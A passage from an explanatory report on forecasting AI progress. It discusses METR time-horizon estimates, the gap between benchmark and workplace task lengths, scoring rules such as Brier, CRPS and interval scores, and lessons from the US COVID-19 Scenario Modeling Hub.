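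METR's figure of 1.9 is less certain than its interval suggests, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR also included unreleased models. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR weighed the evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it.

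Naam's main argument is about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Using data from inside the companies, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some of this gap comes from whose work is timed. An expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the skilled newcomers METR hires, but even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

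Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated success rates for two lengths of research task:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula for the chance of success can convert these rates into rough horizons if each range is represented by its midpoint. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of a year and a half. The 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond the data, but October's agrees with Naam's.

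The same workplace data show fast or slow growth depending on which success rate defines the horizon. The agents improved more on long tasks than the 80% horizon shows, and their success rate fell less steeply as tasks got longer. Lifland expected this change, though two pairs of numbers from one company are weak evidence for it. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers learned what to delegate. OpenAI's success rates for different kinds of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models.

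Naam's figures are strong evidence against using METR's horizon as a direct estimate of what AI can do in a job. They do not show that progress has been slow, since the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, which is a large change. A forecaster interested in whether people can delegate work to AI with little checking should set the success threshold at 80% or higher and use workplace data.

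### Scoring an ensemble

Once a date has passed and people agree on what happened, the simplest score for a probability is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)².

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 30% forecast from the ten-curve example scores 0.49 if the milestone arrives by 2030 and 0.09 if it doesn't. Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a score of 0.21 from forecasting 30%, 0.25 from forecasting 50%, and 0.30 from forecasting 0%.

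An ensemble gives a probability for every year, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses all of them. With yearly steps it is the sum of the Brier scores for "by the end of this year" over the whole window:

CRPS = Σ (P(t) − A(t))²,

where P(t) is the cumulative probability for year t, and A(t) is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 from that year on. If a forecaster puts all the weight on one year, the score is just the number of years by which the forecast missed. The next table compares the ten curves with a forecast that puts all its weight on their median, 2033.

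| Milestone arrives in | Ten curves | All weight on 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 2033 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 2040 | 3.6 | 7 |
| After 2050 (scored up to 2050) | 9.8 | 18 |

The single date scores better than the ten curves if 2033 is exactly right, but its worst scores are worse than theirs. The last row also shows how to score curves that have not crossed. The forecaster adds up the years in the window and does not use the unknown crossing years.

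Sometimes a forecaster publishes only a range, as Cotra did. The interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing it:

interval score = width + (2 / a) × distance outside the range,

where a is the probability that the forecaster left outside. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours leaves out 40%, so each hour of error costs five points. If Sol's horizon settled the question, the score would be 43.5 with the 11.3-hour estimate, 180 with 71 hours, and at least 1,175 with 270. Measured in doublings instead of hours, the three scores would be 3.5, 5.6 and at least 15. That is a fairer comparison for a quantity that grows exponentially, but the result still depends heavily on the treatment of cheating.

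Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. A good forecaster's 80% ranges should contain about 80% of outcomes. Coverage must be paired with another score, because a forecaster could reach 80% by making eight out of ten ranges absurdly wide and the other two impossibly narrow.

### One path is little evidence

A single outcome isn't enough to judge coverage, since the range either contains it or doesn't. If a forecaster's 80% ranges really contain only 60% of outcomes, it takes about 16 independent outcomes for that gap to reach two standard errors.

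The other scores have the same weakness. If one forecaster gives a 30% chance by 2030, another gives 60%, and the milestone arrives by then, the second gets a much better Brier score. But the event was only twice as likely under the second forecast as under the first. A reader who trusted the two equally should now put two-thirds of the weight on the second forecaster. The first forecast could still have been right, since three in ten events with a true chance of 30% happen.

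Successive readings of the time horizon are correlated because they belong to the same path. If the horizon is ahead of a curve in April, it will probably be ahead in May too. The 14 months of fast growth in METR's record are therefore closer to one surprise than to nine separate surprises.

### A record long enough to score

Epidemic forecasters have had far more outcomes to compare with their projections. From December 2020 the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several research teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead. A round usually had four scenarios, which combined two possibilities for each of two uncertain factors, such as the speed of vaccination and the spread of a new variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (Howerton et al., 2023) could draw on nearly 1.8 million national and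 state-level projections from more than a dozen rounds.

A projection could fail because the scenario's assumptions did not come true or because the model was wrong about what would follow from them. On average, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks, until unanticipated new variants made their assumptions wrong. While the assumptions held, the combined projection of all the models was more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained close to the intended share of outcomes.

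The hub combined the models with a linear opinion pool, which averages their probabilities for each outcome. This is the same as pooling all the trajectories, giving each model equal total weight, and finding the weighted share in which the outcome occurs. Another method averages the models' percentiles. If one model assigns 100% probability to 2030 and another to 2040, averaging the percentiles gives 2035, which has zero probability in both models. The linear pool preserves the disagreement by giving 2030 and 2040 a 50% chance each.

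A single wave of infection affected many states at once, so the 1.8 million projections were not independent tests. Even so, they covered several waves and dozens of states, with a new round every few months. AI forecasters have only one frontier of capability to observe. They can ask many questions about the next six months, and good scores would be evidence of skill at short-range forecasting. The hub's results are a reason for caution about relying on that skill over longer periods, since its assumptions typically held for about five months and many of the AI forecasts extend for a decade or more.

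Conditional AI forecasts will also be difficult to score the way Howerton and colleagues did. The hub's evaluators could check vaccination rates and variants against public data. The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional on no deliberate slowdown, so if a milestone comes late after a government has restricted the release of some models, forecasters will first have to agree whether that condition held.
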